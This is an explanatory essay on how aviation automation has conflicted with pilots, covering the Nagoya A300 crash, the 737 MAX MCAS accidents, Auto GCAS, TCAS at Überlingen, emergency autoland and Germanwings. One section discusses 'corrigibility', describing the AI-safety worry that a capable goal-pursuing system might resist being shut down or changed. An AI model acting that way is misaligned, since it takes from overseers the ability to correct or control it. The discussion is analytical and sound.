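Unlike the Air France 447 crew, the pilots on three flights had a sensible reason to push or pull on the controls, but an automatic function moved the aircraft the other way. An Airbus crashed at Nagoya, Japan, in 1994, and two Boeing 737 MAXs crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 610 people in all. The pilots had final authority on paper, because none of these aircraft had hard limits and each crew had a button or switch that could turn the function off.

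An override gives pilots practical authority only if four conditions hold:

1. They know that the function exists and what it can do.
2. They recognise that it is acting.
3. They have a control that defeats it, and know which one it is.
4. They have enough time and strength to use that control.

Small chances of failing each condition add up. If a crew has a 90 percent chance of meeting each one, given that it has met the earlier ones, it has about a 66 percent chance (0.9⁴) of meeting all four.

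### Nagoya: pushing against the autopilot

On the evening of 26 April 1994, China Airlines 140 was approaching Nagoya with 271 people aboard. The aircraft was an A300-600R, an older Airbus without fly-by-wire. The first officer was flying by hand when he accidentally triggered the go lever, which sets the automatic systems to abandon the landing and climb away (a go-around). The lever sits just below the knobs of the thrust levers, and a pilot operates it with the same movement that reduces thrust. Japan's official account, the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), gives this sequence:

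| Time since the go lever | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | At about 1,070 feet, thrust increases and the aircraft starts to level off. The first officer pushes the column forward to get back to the descent path. |
| 13 seconds | One of the pilots engages both autopilots, which are still set to go around. |
| 15 seconds | The stabiliser starts moving nose-up. |
| 32 seconds | The stabiliser has moved from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees, close to its limit. |
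| 44 seconds | The first officer disconnects the autopilots. The stabiliser stays where it is. |
| 52 seconds | Alpha floor adds full thrust. |
| 58 seconds | The captain takes over and pushes the column fully forward, but the aircraft climbs. |
| 66 seconds | The captain gives up the landing and increases thrust again. |
| 81 seconds | The nose is 53 degrees above the horizon. The aircraft has stalled. |
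| 100 seconds | The aircraft hits the ground. Only seven people survive. |

The first officer pushed hard enough to overpower the autopilot's control of the elevators, but the autopilot still controlled the stabiliser and used it to raise the nose while he tried to lower it. At first the two effects roughly cancelled out, and the aircraft resumed its descent. But each degree of stabiliser movement has considerably more effect than a degree of elevator movement, because the stabiliser, including its elevators, has about three times the area of the elevators alone.

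The pilots knew about the autopilot, but probably not what it would do if they pushed against it. The captain had flown 747s and may have thought he could safely overpower it. The A300 allowed something similar when the autopilot was joining the descent path. Its manual presented the override as a defence against a faulty autopilot but warned pilots not to override a working one. These instructions give little help to a pilot who isn't sure whether the autopilot is faulty.

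The pilots also failed to recognise what was happening to the stabiliser, although the captain twice pointed out that the aircraft was in go-around mode. The trim wheels beside them turned as the stabiliser moved, but the cockpit was dark and the wheels were almost silent. Airbus had originally included a sound for this movement. After the British regulator asked it to reduce excessive use of the sound during automatic landings, Airbus disabled it whenever the autopilot was in command.

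The autopilot disconnect button worked, but the more natural controls did not. Pushing the column made the autopilot trim further the other way. The trim switches on the control wheel were disabled, and the cockpit recorder apparently captured someone trying them three times without effect. The crew probably also pressed the landing mode button, but it could not cancel the go-around unless they had first selected other modes for both direction and height.

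After the first officer disconnected the autopilots, the trim switches worked again. If they moved the stabiliser as fast as the autopilot had, a pilot would have needed to hold one down for about 17 seconds to undo the autopilot's trim. The captain applied go-around thrust 22 seconds after the disconnection, so a pilot who knew the stabiliser's position would have had just enough time, but neither pilot seems to have known it. Alpha floor, a function meant to prevent a stall, helped to cause one because its extra thrust raised the nose further.

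### The modification that China Airlines had not installed

Pilots of Airbus aircraft had struggled against the autopilot for control of the stabiliser in 1985, 1989 and 1991. In the 1991 incident, an Interflug A310 approaching Moscow pitched up severely three times before its crew regained control.

In June 1993, Airbus offered new software for the A300-600 that would disconnect the autopilot if a pilot pushed or pulled the column with more than 15 kg of force while the aircraft was in go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus classed the change as "recommended", one step below "mandatory". China Airlines decided to install it when its flight control computers next needed repair, but none went for repair in the ten months before the accident.

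The autopilots on China Airlines 140 were engaged only between roughly 900 and 550 feet above the ground, so the new software would have been active throughout. The commission thought the software would have kept the stabiliser from reaching its dangerous position. It would have made the action the pilots were already taking work, but it would not have given them any legal authority they lacked, since they could already disconnect the autopilot.

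Four months after the accident, the NTSB (1994) told the FAA that Boeing and Douglas autopilots already had several means of disconnecting when a pilot opposed them, at any height and in any mode. One was a set of switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser trim when the pilot moved the column the opposite way. The NTSB thought an automatic disconnection or a warning of stabiliser movement would probably have prevented the accident. It also worried that Airbus's new software still did nothing below 400 feet.

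France made the modification compulsory in August 1994 and gave airlines 24 months to complete it. The FAA allowed only 60 days from November. According to the Japanese commission, China Airlines had finished by September. The commission listed twelve causes, many of them crew errors, but it advised the French authorities that training could achieve only so much because people think less well under stress. It therefore wanted a review of the automation itself.

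### The FAA's human factors report

The accident also led the FAA to study how pilots interact with automation on Boeing, Airbus, McDonnell Douglas and Fokker airliners. Its team included specialists from NASA and the European authorities, with university researchers as advisers. The resulting report, *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), concluded that pilots' problems with automation were not confined to one manufacturer. Highly automated aircraft had a better safety record than the previous generation, but pilots often asked, "Why did it do that?", and for every type it studied, the team heard concerns that pilots lost track of which mode the automation was in.

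None of the team's recommendations chose between hard and soft limits or said who should prevail in a conflict. They dealt mostly with whether pilots could use the authority they had:

- Airlines' manuals and training should explain when an autopilot will engage, disengage or change mode, and when pilots should use a mode with more or less authority.
- Pilots should receive a consistent explanation of the manufacturer's and the airline's automation philosophies.
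- The FAA should review the autopilots on all large airliners for their potential to put the aircraft at a dangerous speed or attitude.
- Certification should include an evaluation of whether a cockpit design leads crews into errors, and what would follow from those errors.

The first two concern what pilots know, while the other two make regulators responsible for finding hazards before pilots encounter them. The team noted that the certification rules of the time treated pilot workload as the main human factor. A design could pass a workload test and still mislead a pilot about what the aircraft was doing.

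### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, is the latest version of a 1960s airliner with conventional controls. Its engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and sit further forward. At high angles of attack, they produce lift that tends to raise the nose. As a pilot pulled towards a stall, the column would therefore not have grown heavier as certification rules require. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabiliser nose-down at high angles of attack if the flaps were up and the autopilot was off. MCAS was intended for a rare manoeuvre and would never have activated on a normal flight.

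Four features of the original design made it dangerous when a sensor was wrong, as KNKT's report on Lion Air 610 explains:

- MCAS used one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. It ran in one of two flight control computers, which took turns from flight to flight, and each computer read the sensor on its own side.
- A single command could move the stabiliser up to 2.5 degrees, out of a total range of about 17. Boeing had originally planned a maximum of about 0.6 degrees, but raised it so that MCAS would also work at lower speeds.
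- If a pilot stopped MCAS with the trim switches on the control wheel, it reset. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS issued a new command.
- Pulling the column back did not stop it. On all earlier 737s, moving the column one way cut off stabiliser trim in the other direction. MCAS had to trim nose-down while the pilot was pulling, so Boeing disabled this cutoff while MCAS was active.

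The cutoff that Boeing disabled was one of the safeguards that the NTSB had contrasted with the A300's design after Nagoya.

The reset made a small correction almost useless. If MCAS moved the stabiliser 2.5 degrees nose-down and the pilot trimmed back 0.2 degrees, the stabiliser was still 2.3 degrees further nose-down than before, and the pilot's input had reset MCAS so that it could act again. Boeing had assumed that pilots would keep trimming until they no longer had to pull back on the control column. If they did so each time, MCAS could not build up a large nose-down trim.

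Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and training. The company wanted pilots of earlier 737s to move to the MAX without simulator sessions. In its final report on the aircraft, the House Transportation Committee examined what that goal meant for MCAS.

The crew could stop MCAS altogether with either of two cutout switches behind the thrust levers. Each switch cut power to the motor that moved the stabiliser, so the pilots then had to turn the trim wheels by hand.

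### Lion Air 610

Lion Air 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 and crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes later, killing all 189 people aboard (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*). The left angle-of-attack sensor, which a repair company had miscalibrated, read about 21 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's stick shaker started just after take-off, and alerts showed that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed. MCAS began trimming nose-down after the crew retracted the flaps.

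The pilots did not meet the first condition because nobody had told them that MCAS existed. It was also hard to recognise. The trim wheels turned when it acted, but 737 pilots often see them turn after take-off, when another function adjusts the trim. Pilots had a checklist for a runaway stabiliser, but a runaway stabiliser usually moves continuously, whereas MCAS stopped whenever they trimmed.

Boeing had meant every MAX to show an alert when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which about a fifth of airlines had bought. Boeing found the mistake in 2017, decided it did not affect safety, and scheduled a correction for 2020. Lion Air had not bought the display. The alert would have helped the crew identify the source of the false data, though it would not have revealed MCAS.

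For several minutes, the captain kept control by trimming nose-up after each MCAS command, but he did not tell the first officer he was doing this. The first officer was looking for the unreliable airspeed checklist, which took him about four minutes to find, while air traffic control gave the crew eight heading changes.

When the captain handed over the controls, the trim indicator stood at 5.4 units, where each unit is a degree and zero is fully nose-down. MCAS then ran for eight seconds and moved the trim to 3.4. The first officer trimmed back only to 3.6. One more full command could move it to 1.1, and another could move it to the nose-down stop. At the rate recorded on this flight, a full command takes about ten seconds and the pause between commands adds five, so a pilot who makes only small corrections could lose almost all the nose-up trim in well under a minute. The first officer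 pulled with up to 103 pounds of force, but the aircraft kept descending.

The captain had shown that a pilot could counter MCAS with the trim switches. Unlike the Nagoya crew, who nearly ran out of time, this crew had some minutes to find that control. But they had no explanation for what they were fighting, and the captain, the only one who had found an effective response, didn't pass it on.

The same fault had occurred on this aircraft the night before, on a flight from Denpasar to Jakarta. That crew did not know about MCAS either, but they recognised that the stabiliser was moving when it should not, used the cutout switches, and trimmed by hand for most of the flight. So a crew could defeat the function without knowing about it, if they recognised its effect. But this crew had discussed the aircraft's recent problems with an engineer before leaving, and a third pilot in the cockpit helped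 them with checklists and monitoring, so this one success is weak evidence that an ordinary crew of two would manage.

The captain of that flight reported the airspeed and altitude alerts but not the stick shaker, the moving stabiliser or the use of the cutout switches, which were back in their normal position when the engineer arrived. As a result, the next crew did not have the best available clue to the problem.

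### Ethiopian 302

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent information about MCAS to every operator of the 737 MAX. Four months later, on 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. Key.Aero reports that all 157 people aboard died. Together, the two MAX accidents killed 346 people.

The left angle-of-attack sensor failed shortly after take-off. The NTSB concluded that a foreign object, most likely a bird, had knocked off its vane. Once the flaps were up, MCAS trimmed nose-down twice. The pilots countered it with the trim switches and then used the cutout switches, as Boeing's new guidance instructed. They recognised the problem and stopped MCAS within about two minutes of the first warning signs, a much better response than the Lion Air crew had managed.

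But the stabiliser was still much too far nose-down, and the cutout switches had disconnected power from the motor that could move it back. The crew had left the engines at take-off thrust, so the aircraft was accelerating past its maximum operating speed. The air loads on the stabiliser rose with the speed, and the first officer tried to turn the trim wheel by hand but could not. With both pilots tiring from pulling on their columns, the crew apparently restored power to the motor. They trimmed nose-up only briefly. Five seconds later, MCAS acted for the last time, and the aircraft dived into the ground.

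This crew came closest to meeting all four conditions but failed on the last because they were not strong enough to turn the trim wheel. They could have avoided this by reducing thrust early or by trimming fully nose-up before using the cutout switches. But the stick shaker was warning them of an imminent stall, which gave them a reason not to slow down.

The MAX's cutout switches were also less selective than those on the previous generation of 737s. On the older aircraft, one switch disabled automatic trim and left the pilots' own trim switches working. On the MAX, either switch disabled both, so to stop MCAS from trimming further, the crew had to give up their own trim switches, the best means of undoing the trim it had already applied.

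Investigators disagreed about how much weight to give the crew's actions. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* summarises Ethiopia's final report, which named repeated MCAS commands from a false sensor reading as the probable cause. Flightradar24 notes that the American and French agencies, unusually, published separate comments. The NTSB also objected to the Ethiopian finding that pilots lacked documentation, because Boeing had supplied it. That objection is fair for the first condition but does not address the fourth, since documentation does not reduce the force needed to turn the trim wheel.

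### The redesign and the new requirements

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months. In the new software, MCAS acts only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree, and only once for each event, according to GlobalSpec's *Human error, lax reporting and MCAS all contributed to fatal Boeing crash*. Boeing also capped its effect so that a pilot can always counter it by pulling on the column. The changes gave the pilots' ordinary controls most of their old effect:

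| The pilot's action | Earlier 737s | MAX as first delivered | MAX after the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulls the column back | Cuts off nose-down trim | MCAS keeps trimming | Can outweigh all the trim that MCAS applies |
| Uses the trim switches | Overrides automatic trim | Stops MCAS, which can act again after five seconds | Stops MCAS, which does not repeat |
| Uses the cutout switches | One switch stops automatic trim alone | Either switch stops all electric trim | Either switch stops all electric trim |

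When the FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, it required airlines to install this software and a working sensor-disagreement alert, test the angle-of-attack sensors, and follow revised emergency procedures. Pilots also had to train in a simulator, a requirement Boeing had worked to avoid. European regulators also let crews silence a false stick shaker by pulling its circuit breaker.

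Requiring two sensors to agree means that MCAS will sometimes be unavailable. This does little harm, because an aircraft needs MCAS only if a pilot flies close to a stall, and a sensor fault is unlikely to happen at the same time. An Airbus designer cannot accept such interruptions as easily, because pilots may be relying on the angle-of-attack protection when it becomes unavailable.

### Did Boeing abandon its philosophy or rely on it?

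One view of the MAX accidents is that Boeing broke its stated principle of leaving final authority with the pilot. The company installed a function that moved the stabiliser against the pilot's pull, disabled the cutoff that would have let that pull stop the movement, and did not tell pilots. On this view, Boeing should follow its own principle.

Another view is that the principle itself made the design look safe. If the pilot can always overrule the automation, an engineer can count the pilot as the backup for a faulty sensor, and one sensor may then seem enough. Boeing's safety assessment fits this account. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that the company assumed a crew would respond correctly within three seconds and never simulated repeated MCAS activations. FlightGlobal's *Boeing wrongly assumed pilots would quickly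 trim out MCAS* reports that Boeing also mistakenly expected pilots to pull back and then trim away the force.

The first view explains the disabled cutoff better. Boeing's philosophy did not require it to remove the most natural override, and a 777 pilot who pulls hard enough can still raise the nose. But the single sensor is hard to explain without the second view. Airbus gave its computers three angle-of-attack sensors and a voting system partly because its pilots could not overpower a false protection. Boeing's engineers could conclude from the trim and cutout switches that pilots still had final authority. That was true on paper, so the principle did not help them see that anything was wrong.

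The second view has limits, because Airbus has also relied on the pilot as a backup. It expected A300 pilots to disconnect an autopilot that was working against them, and made the software that would disconnect it automatically an optional addition. The FAA also accepted Boeing's assumptions. Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia’s devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) quotes KNKT's finding that the likelihood of losing control was given too little thought during both design and certification. In September 2019, the NTSB sent the FAA seven recommendations about how manufacturers predict pilots' responses when several alerts sound at once. Twenty-three years earlier, the human factors team had asked for certification to examine pilot errors of this kind.

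Both accounts are probably true, and they support the same test for an override. A manufacturer that relies on pilots to catch a fault should show that ordinary crews catch it in time when they are surprised and the other alarms are sounding. Boeing's principle did not require that test, and a principle that gave the computer final authority would not require it either.

### Was MCAS a failure of corrigibility?

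In 2019, a writer on AI safety described MCAS as a failure of *corrigibility*. In that field, a corrigible system is one that helps its operators correct it, or at least does not resist. The writer compared MCAS with a car's cruise control, which disengages when the driver brakes. MCAS instead resumed after each correction by the pilot.

The obvious objection is that MCAS was a fixed routine with no aims of its own. It did not model the pilots, anticipate that they would switch it off, or do anything to stop them from using the cutout switches. Researchers worry about corrigibility mainly because a capable system pursuing a goal might resist being shut down or changed, since either would stop it from achieving the goal. MCAS would not have resisted a software update, as the writer conceded. It repeated its command because engineers had programmed a five-second reset, assuming that pilots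 would trim fully.

The comparison therefore accurately describes what the pilots experienced, but it is poor evidence about why a more capable machine might resist people. The Nagoya autopilot is a slightly better example. Its target was the climb of a go-around, and it adjusted the stabiliser to correct any departure from that climb. It could not distinguish the first officer's push from a gust of wind, so the more he pushed, the more it trimmed against him. This happened because the autopilot had a target and no rule to stop when the pilot pushed on the controls, and it did not require the autopilot to want anything.

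## Automation that takes over only in an emergency

The Nagoya autopilot and MCAS worked against pilots who were awake and trying to save their aircraft. Engineers can avoid most such conflicts by having automation intervene only when a crash is seconds away, by which time a competent pilot would already have acted. Fighters, business jets and some airliners now have such functions. They respond to a predicted collision or to signs that nobody is able to fly the aircraft, whereas an Airbus's hard limits apply at the edge of the flight envelope.

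### Pulling a fighter away from the ground

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have fainted in a hard turn. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes of undamaged aircraft into the ground. The US Air Force first tried warnings, but according to Air Force Magazine, it put six warning systems on the F-16 without changing the accident rate per flight hour. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and conscious pilots ignored the warnings or switched them off because they sounded too early.

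The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the Air Force began fitting to F-16s in 2014, flies the escape itself:

1. The computer locates the aircraft on a stored terrain map and builds a profile of the highest ground ahead.
2. It continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if an escape began now. In Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, this path consists of a short delay, a roll to wings level, a 5 g pull and a climb.
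3. Two arrowheads on the pilot's display move together as the margin shrinks.
4. When the predicted path touches the terrain profile, the autopilot flies the escape, then hands control back.

Engineers set the margin in seconds because no single height suits every dive. By the pull-up formula used earlier for airliners, a jet at 200 m/s loses about 137 m in a 5 g pull from a 30-degree dive, but only 4 m from a 5-degree descent. Starting the pull half a second early requires another 50 m of height in the dive and 9 m in the descent. A fixed trigger at 187 m would be just high enough for the dive, but it would constantly interrupt a pilot flying low on purpose.

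To find out how late the system could act, test pilots flew towards the ground at many angles and pulled up when they felt they had to. They rarely left themselves less than about 1.5 seconds. The designers set Auto GCAS to act with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left. By then, a pilot who knew where the ground was would almost certainly have pulled up, so not pulling up is good evidence that the pilot is unaware of the ground or unconscious. Billings wanted automation to take account of the pilot's intent, and the late trigger largely achieves this without any sensor that monitors the pilot.

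Skoog ranked the design rules: first do no harm, then do not impede the pilot, and only then prevent collisions. The order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports interviews with 15 test pilots, whose trust depended mainly on the absence of false alarms. A system that acted earlier might prevent slightly more crashes when switched on, but more pilots would fly with it off.

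### What the pilot can do during the escape

The developers initially let the pilot override the escape at any moment, because pilots insisted on final authority. *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an account of the 1998 test flights, reports that they changed this because an override lasting 0.3 seconds could lose the aircraft hundreds of feet. They locked the pilot out of roll and yaw during the escape, but let the pilot pull harder. The pilot could also cancel the escape with a switch on the stick or by pushing forward with 19 pounds of force.

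This arrangement separates a deliberate override from an accidental one. A startled or half-conscious pilot may move the stick sideways, but is less likely to press a particular switch. It also avoids the load-limit problem that Rogers raised for airliners. The first pilot the system saved joined in the recovery, pulling 7 g, and recovered about 1,300 feet higher than the autopilot would have alone.

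The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of its Israeli business repeated those figures in December 2026 when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Both counts assume that the pilots would otherwise have crashed, which is reasonable when less than a second remained. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes one case, in which a trainee fainted in a turn and woke to find the aircraft already rolling upright.

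The counts don't include accidents that the system failed to prevent. Auto GCAS can also be unavailable when a pilot needs it. An F-16 in South Korea lost it, along with other equipment, in a partial electrical failure, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. Lyons and colleagues also warned that pilots might fly more aggressively if they expected the system to save them. Airbus's protections raise the same worry, but it is weaker for Auto GCAS because a pilot who relies on it has to accept a violent escape less than a second from disaster.

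The Air Force moved the technology to the F-35 in 2019. On that aircraft, the system first prompts the pilot and takes over if the pilot does not respond (Host, *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As*). Aviation Week (2026) reports that the US Navy is about to fit the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers.

Civil aircraft are harder to protect in this way. Their autopilots generally command less than 2 g, and a 2 g pull-up loses four times as much height as a 5 g one, so the escape has to start earlier, when an alert pilot may still be approaching a ridge on purpose. In the FAA-sponsored study *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) tested a version for light aircraft on 53 flights. Their early data suggest that gentler escapes can work if the computer can choose among several directions,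 such as turning along a valley instead of climbing over its end. LeClair and colleagues also require that the pilot be able to disconnect the system immediately.

### Blending the pilot's commands with the computer's

Auto GCAS changes abruptly from the pilot's commands to its own. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a gradual alternative called Guardrails. They tested it in September 2024 on the VISTA, an F-16 modified for trying out control software. Guardrails mixes two commands:

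command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ = e^(−βh)

The backup command flies the aircraft through a safe manoeuvre, which in these tests is a level turn away from danger. The quantity h is the smallest safety margin the aircraft would have during that manoeuvre if it began now, and β sets how sharply control shifts. λ is almost 0 far from any limit, where the pilot flies normally, and rises to 1 at the limit, where the pilot's command has no effect.

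Suppose a pilot pushes towards an altitude floor by commanding 0.5 g, while the backup manoeuvre calls for 2 g. At λ = 1/3, where h is about 1.10/β, the mixture is 1 g, which is enough to hold a level path. If the pilot pushes harder and commands 0 g, the mixture reaches 1 g at λ = 1/2, where h is about 0.69/β. Pushing harder gets the pilot closer to the floor but in theory never through it, so Guardrails feels like a soft limit during the approach and becomes a hard limit at the floor.

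On five flights, the pilots tried to break limits on altitude, load factor and position. Guardrails kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and out of forbidden airspace, even when a pilot repeatedly banked towards it. The load factor exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the real aircraft responded in a more complicated way than the software's model. The mathematical guarantee applies to that model, which leaves out wind and angle of attack.

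When a pilot kept pushing against the altitude floor, the aircraft began to bounce gently. As it sank, control shifted towards the backup command, which pulled it up until the pilot's push took effect again. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bouncing by shifting control to the computer more sharply or by choosing a more forceful backup manoeuvre. They did neither, because they gave high priority to letting the pilot keep authority near the limit.

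That was a sensible choice at 18,700 feet with a test pilot pushing on purpose. It would be harder to defend near real terrain, since a pilot who keeps pushing towards a mountain is probably confused. Partial authority is most useful when the pilot and the automation may each be partly right. Auto GCAS activates only when the pilot is almost certainly wrong, so it can reasonably lock out the pilot's roll commands altogether. Singletary and colleagues also intend Guardrails to supervise AI pilots, but a human flew these tests.

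### Überlingen and the order of authority

In a near-collision between two aircraft, each crew's safe choice depends on what the other crew does. Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and estimates the time to the closest approach by dividing distance by closing speed. Two airliners 16 km apart and closing at 900 knots have about 35 seconds. TCAS first alerts the pilots to the traffic, then, if necessary, instructs them to climb or descend. The units on the two aircraft coordinate, so one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend".

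On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tu-154 with 69 people aboard and a DHL 757 freighter with two pilots were both at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, working alone at two workstations, noticed the conflict late.

| Time before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 43 seconds | The controller instructs the Tu-154 to descend. |
| 36 seconds | TCAS commands the Tu-154 to climb and the 757 to descend. Both aircraft descend. |
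| 29 seconds | The controller, who does not know about the TCAS commands, repeats his instruction. |
| 22 seconds | TCAS commands the 757 to descend faster. |
| 8 seconds | TCAS commands the Tu-154 to climb faster. |
| 0 seconds | The aircraft collide at about 34,900 feet. All 71 people die. |

If both crews had followed their TCAS commands after a five-second delay, climbing or descending at the standard 1,500 feet per minute, the planes would have passed more than 1,400 feet apart. Germany's BFU listed the controller's late reaction and the Tu-154 crew's descent against the TCAS command as the immediate causes. But it found that the international rules and the manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tu-154's manual described the controller's instructions as the main protection and TCAS as an addition. Seventeen months earlier, a Japan Airlines 747 had nearly hit another of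 the airline's jets after its crew followed a controller's instruction instead of the TCAS command.

In 2003 ICAO made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS command even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the command. The rule gives TCAS priority over the controller but leaves final authority with the pilot.

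This rule makes sense even if TCAS's instructions are no better than a controller's, because TCAS coordinates both aircraft, while a controller speaks to one crew at a time and may not know what TCAS has commanded. At Überlingen, the 757's crew followed TCAS while the Tu-154's crew followed the controller. Relying on either one alone would probably have been safer. Engineers later improved the TCAS software so that it reverses its commands more reliably when one aircraft goes the wrong way.

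Pilots can also respond to TCAS too slowly, too sharply or in the wrong direction. Airbus therefore introduced an autopilot function, first certified on the A380 in 2009, that flies the TCAS command if the autopilot is already on. If the pilots are flying by hand, it shows them how to steer. The pilots can disconnect the autopilot at any time, so the function extends a task they have already delegated.

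The Air Force's automatic air-collision avoidance system for fighters goes further. Air Force Magazine reports that the aircraft exchange possible escape manoeuvres by data link, select a combination and fly it at the last moment. One of the nine manoeuvres holds the aircraft on its course and locks out the controls. The lockout is justified because a pilot who swerved could hit another aircraft whose escape depended on that course being held.

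### When nobody is able to fly

In some emergencies there is time to act, but the pilots are incapacitated. In August 2005, a Helios Airways 737 climbed out of Cyprus without pressurising. Its pilots lost consciousness, and the autopilot kept following its last instructions until the fuel ran out near Athens. The crash killed all 121 people aboard.

Automatic emergency descent is meant for crews who lose consciousness when the cabin loses pressure. On some Gulfstream business jets, if cabin pressure is lost above 40,000 feet with the autopilot on, the aircraft turns off its route and descends to 15,000 feet. The Airbus A350 has a similar function, which starts a descent to breathable air or the lowest safe altitude if the crew does not respond to the warning. Conscious pilots can cancel the descent by taking over from the autopilot. An unnecessary descent may disrupt traffic below, but it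 does far less harm than leaving an unconscious crew at cruising altitude.

Emergency autoland flies the aircraft all the way to landing. Garmin's version, first certified in 2020 on a small Piper turboprop, starts when a passenger presses a button or when the system detects signs that the pilot is incapacitated. It chooses an airport based on weather, fuel and runway length, broadcasts the landing plan, lands, and stops the engine. A pilot can cancel it by disconnecting the autopilot.

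Its first use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025, when a King Air turboprop lost cabin pressure over Colorado with two pilots and no passengers aboard. According to the operator, the pilots put on oxygen masks, and the low cabin pressure activated the system automatically. They were in cloud and icing conditions above mountains, and chose to leave the system on and monitor it. It landed the aircraft safely near Denver.

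The flight is good evidence that the system works, but the system probably did not save the two pilots' lives, because both were conscious and could have flown. The automatic radio message wrongly reported pilot incapacitation because the system had inferred the pilots' condition from the cabin pressure. This error did little harm because the pilots could cancel the takeover. The operator also said that the pilots could not take back part of the flying and leave the rest to the system.

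Lower reliability than an ordinary autopilot's can be acceptable in a system used only in emergencies. LeClair and colleagues note that regulators accepted less redundancy for emergency autoland because a crash was very likely without intervention. A system that lands successfully 95 times in 100 would be unacceptable on routine flights but a great improvement for passengers whose only pilot has died. This argument holds only if the system rarely activates when nothing is wrong.

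Unlike automation that takes over only in an emergency, Embraer's automatic take-off system acts before anything has gone wrong. It engages at the start of the take-off roll and controls pitch and bank without pilot input (Daleo, 2026, *Brazil Certifies Embraer's Auto Takeoff System for E195-E2*). Brazil's regulator certified it in November 2026, and Embraer describes it as the first of its kind on a commercial aircraft. The FAA is still deciding its own terms, and its proposed conditions cover the runway distance needed if the speed at which the nose rises varies (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System*).

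The lower-reliability argument does not apply to a function that flies ordinary take-offs. If the function raises the nose too early or too far, the pilots have perhaps a second or two to notice and correct the error, so they have little practical authority even if they can disconnect it. Regulators therefore have good reason to judge the system mainly by how accurately it flies.

### A pilot who means harm

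All these designs assume that a pilot who is able to fly wants to avoid a crash. On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings 9525, an A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, waited until the captain left the cockpit, then locked him out. He changed the autopilot's target altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. The aircraft descended for about ten minutes and hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. The BEA concluded that he had acted deliberately and found that he had briefly selected 100 feet several times on the previous flight, apparently as a rehearsal.

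Envelope protection did not stop him because the aircraft never left its envelope. It descended at about 3,500 feet per minute, with its wings nearly level and its speed at or below the maximum. The protections limit how an aircraft flies but have no information about where it is going. The ground-proximity system had that information and sounded warnings for the last 25 seconds, but it could not change the aircraft's path.

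An A320 with a version of Auto GCAS might have pulled up, but the co-pilot could have switched it off. Any cancel button meant for overriding a faulty system is also available to a pilot who wants to crash. Removing the button would not fully solve the problem, because a ground-avoidance system has to let the aircraft land. On the 1998 test F-16, lowering the landing gear put the system on standby, and a pilot intent on crashing could also lower the gear.

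An autopilot that nobody aboard could switch off would avoid this difficulty by taking over the whole flight, including the landing. Boeing patented one in 2006 as a defense against hijackers. The crew, people on the ground, or sensors detecting force on the cockpit door could activate it, and it would have its own power supply to prevent anyone aboard from disabling it. Such a system would not need to identify the attacker. On Germanwings 9525, the captain was beating on the door, but an automatic landing would have been the right response no matter who was outside.

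After the Germanwings crash, the head of Germany's air traffic control company suggested developing a way to take control of an airliner from the ground. The German pilots' union, Vereinigung Cockpit, objected that others could misuse it. An attacker who gained access to the control link could seize an aircraft whose pilots could not resist, and might reach many aircraft from one place.

A second objection is that an autopilot designed to resist the crew would have to ignore the kind of action that let the crew of Lufthansa 1829 recover. They cut off the false data that was making the automation push the nose down. Crews may also need to cut electrical power to stop a fire, and a separate supply that they cannot reach could keep feeding the fire.

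The uninterruptible autopilot could not stop a determined pilot by controlling only the flight path. In 1999 an EgyptAir 767 dived into the Atlantic, killing 217 people. The NTSB attributed the dive to the relief first officer's inputs, a finding that Egypt rejected. It also recorded that the fuel switches for both engines had moved to cutoff. The autopilot would therefore need to control the fuel, hydraulics and electrical power as well, which would take away the crew's means of dealing with engine fires and other failures.

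Mistaken takeovers would also have to be extremely rare. Suppose a pilot deliberately crashes one flight in 50 million, and the system takes over by mistake on one flight in a million. It would then take over 50 normal flights for every flight a pilot tried to crash. If it crashed one in 50 of those normal flights, it would destroy as many aircraft as it could save.

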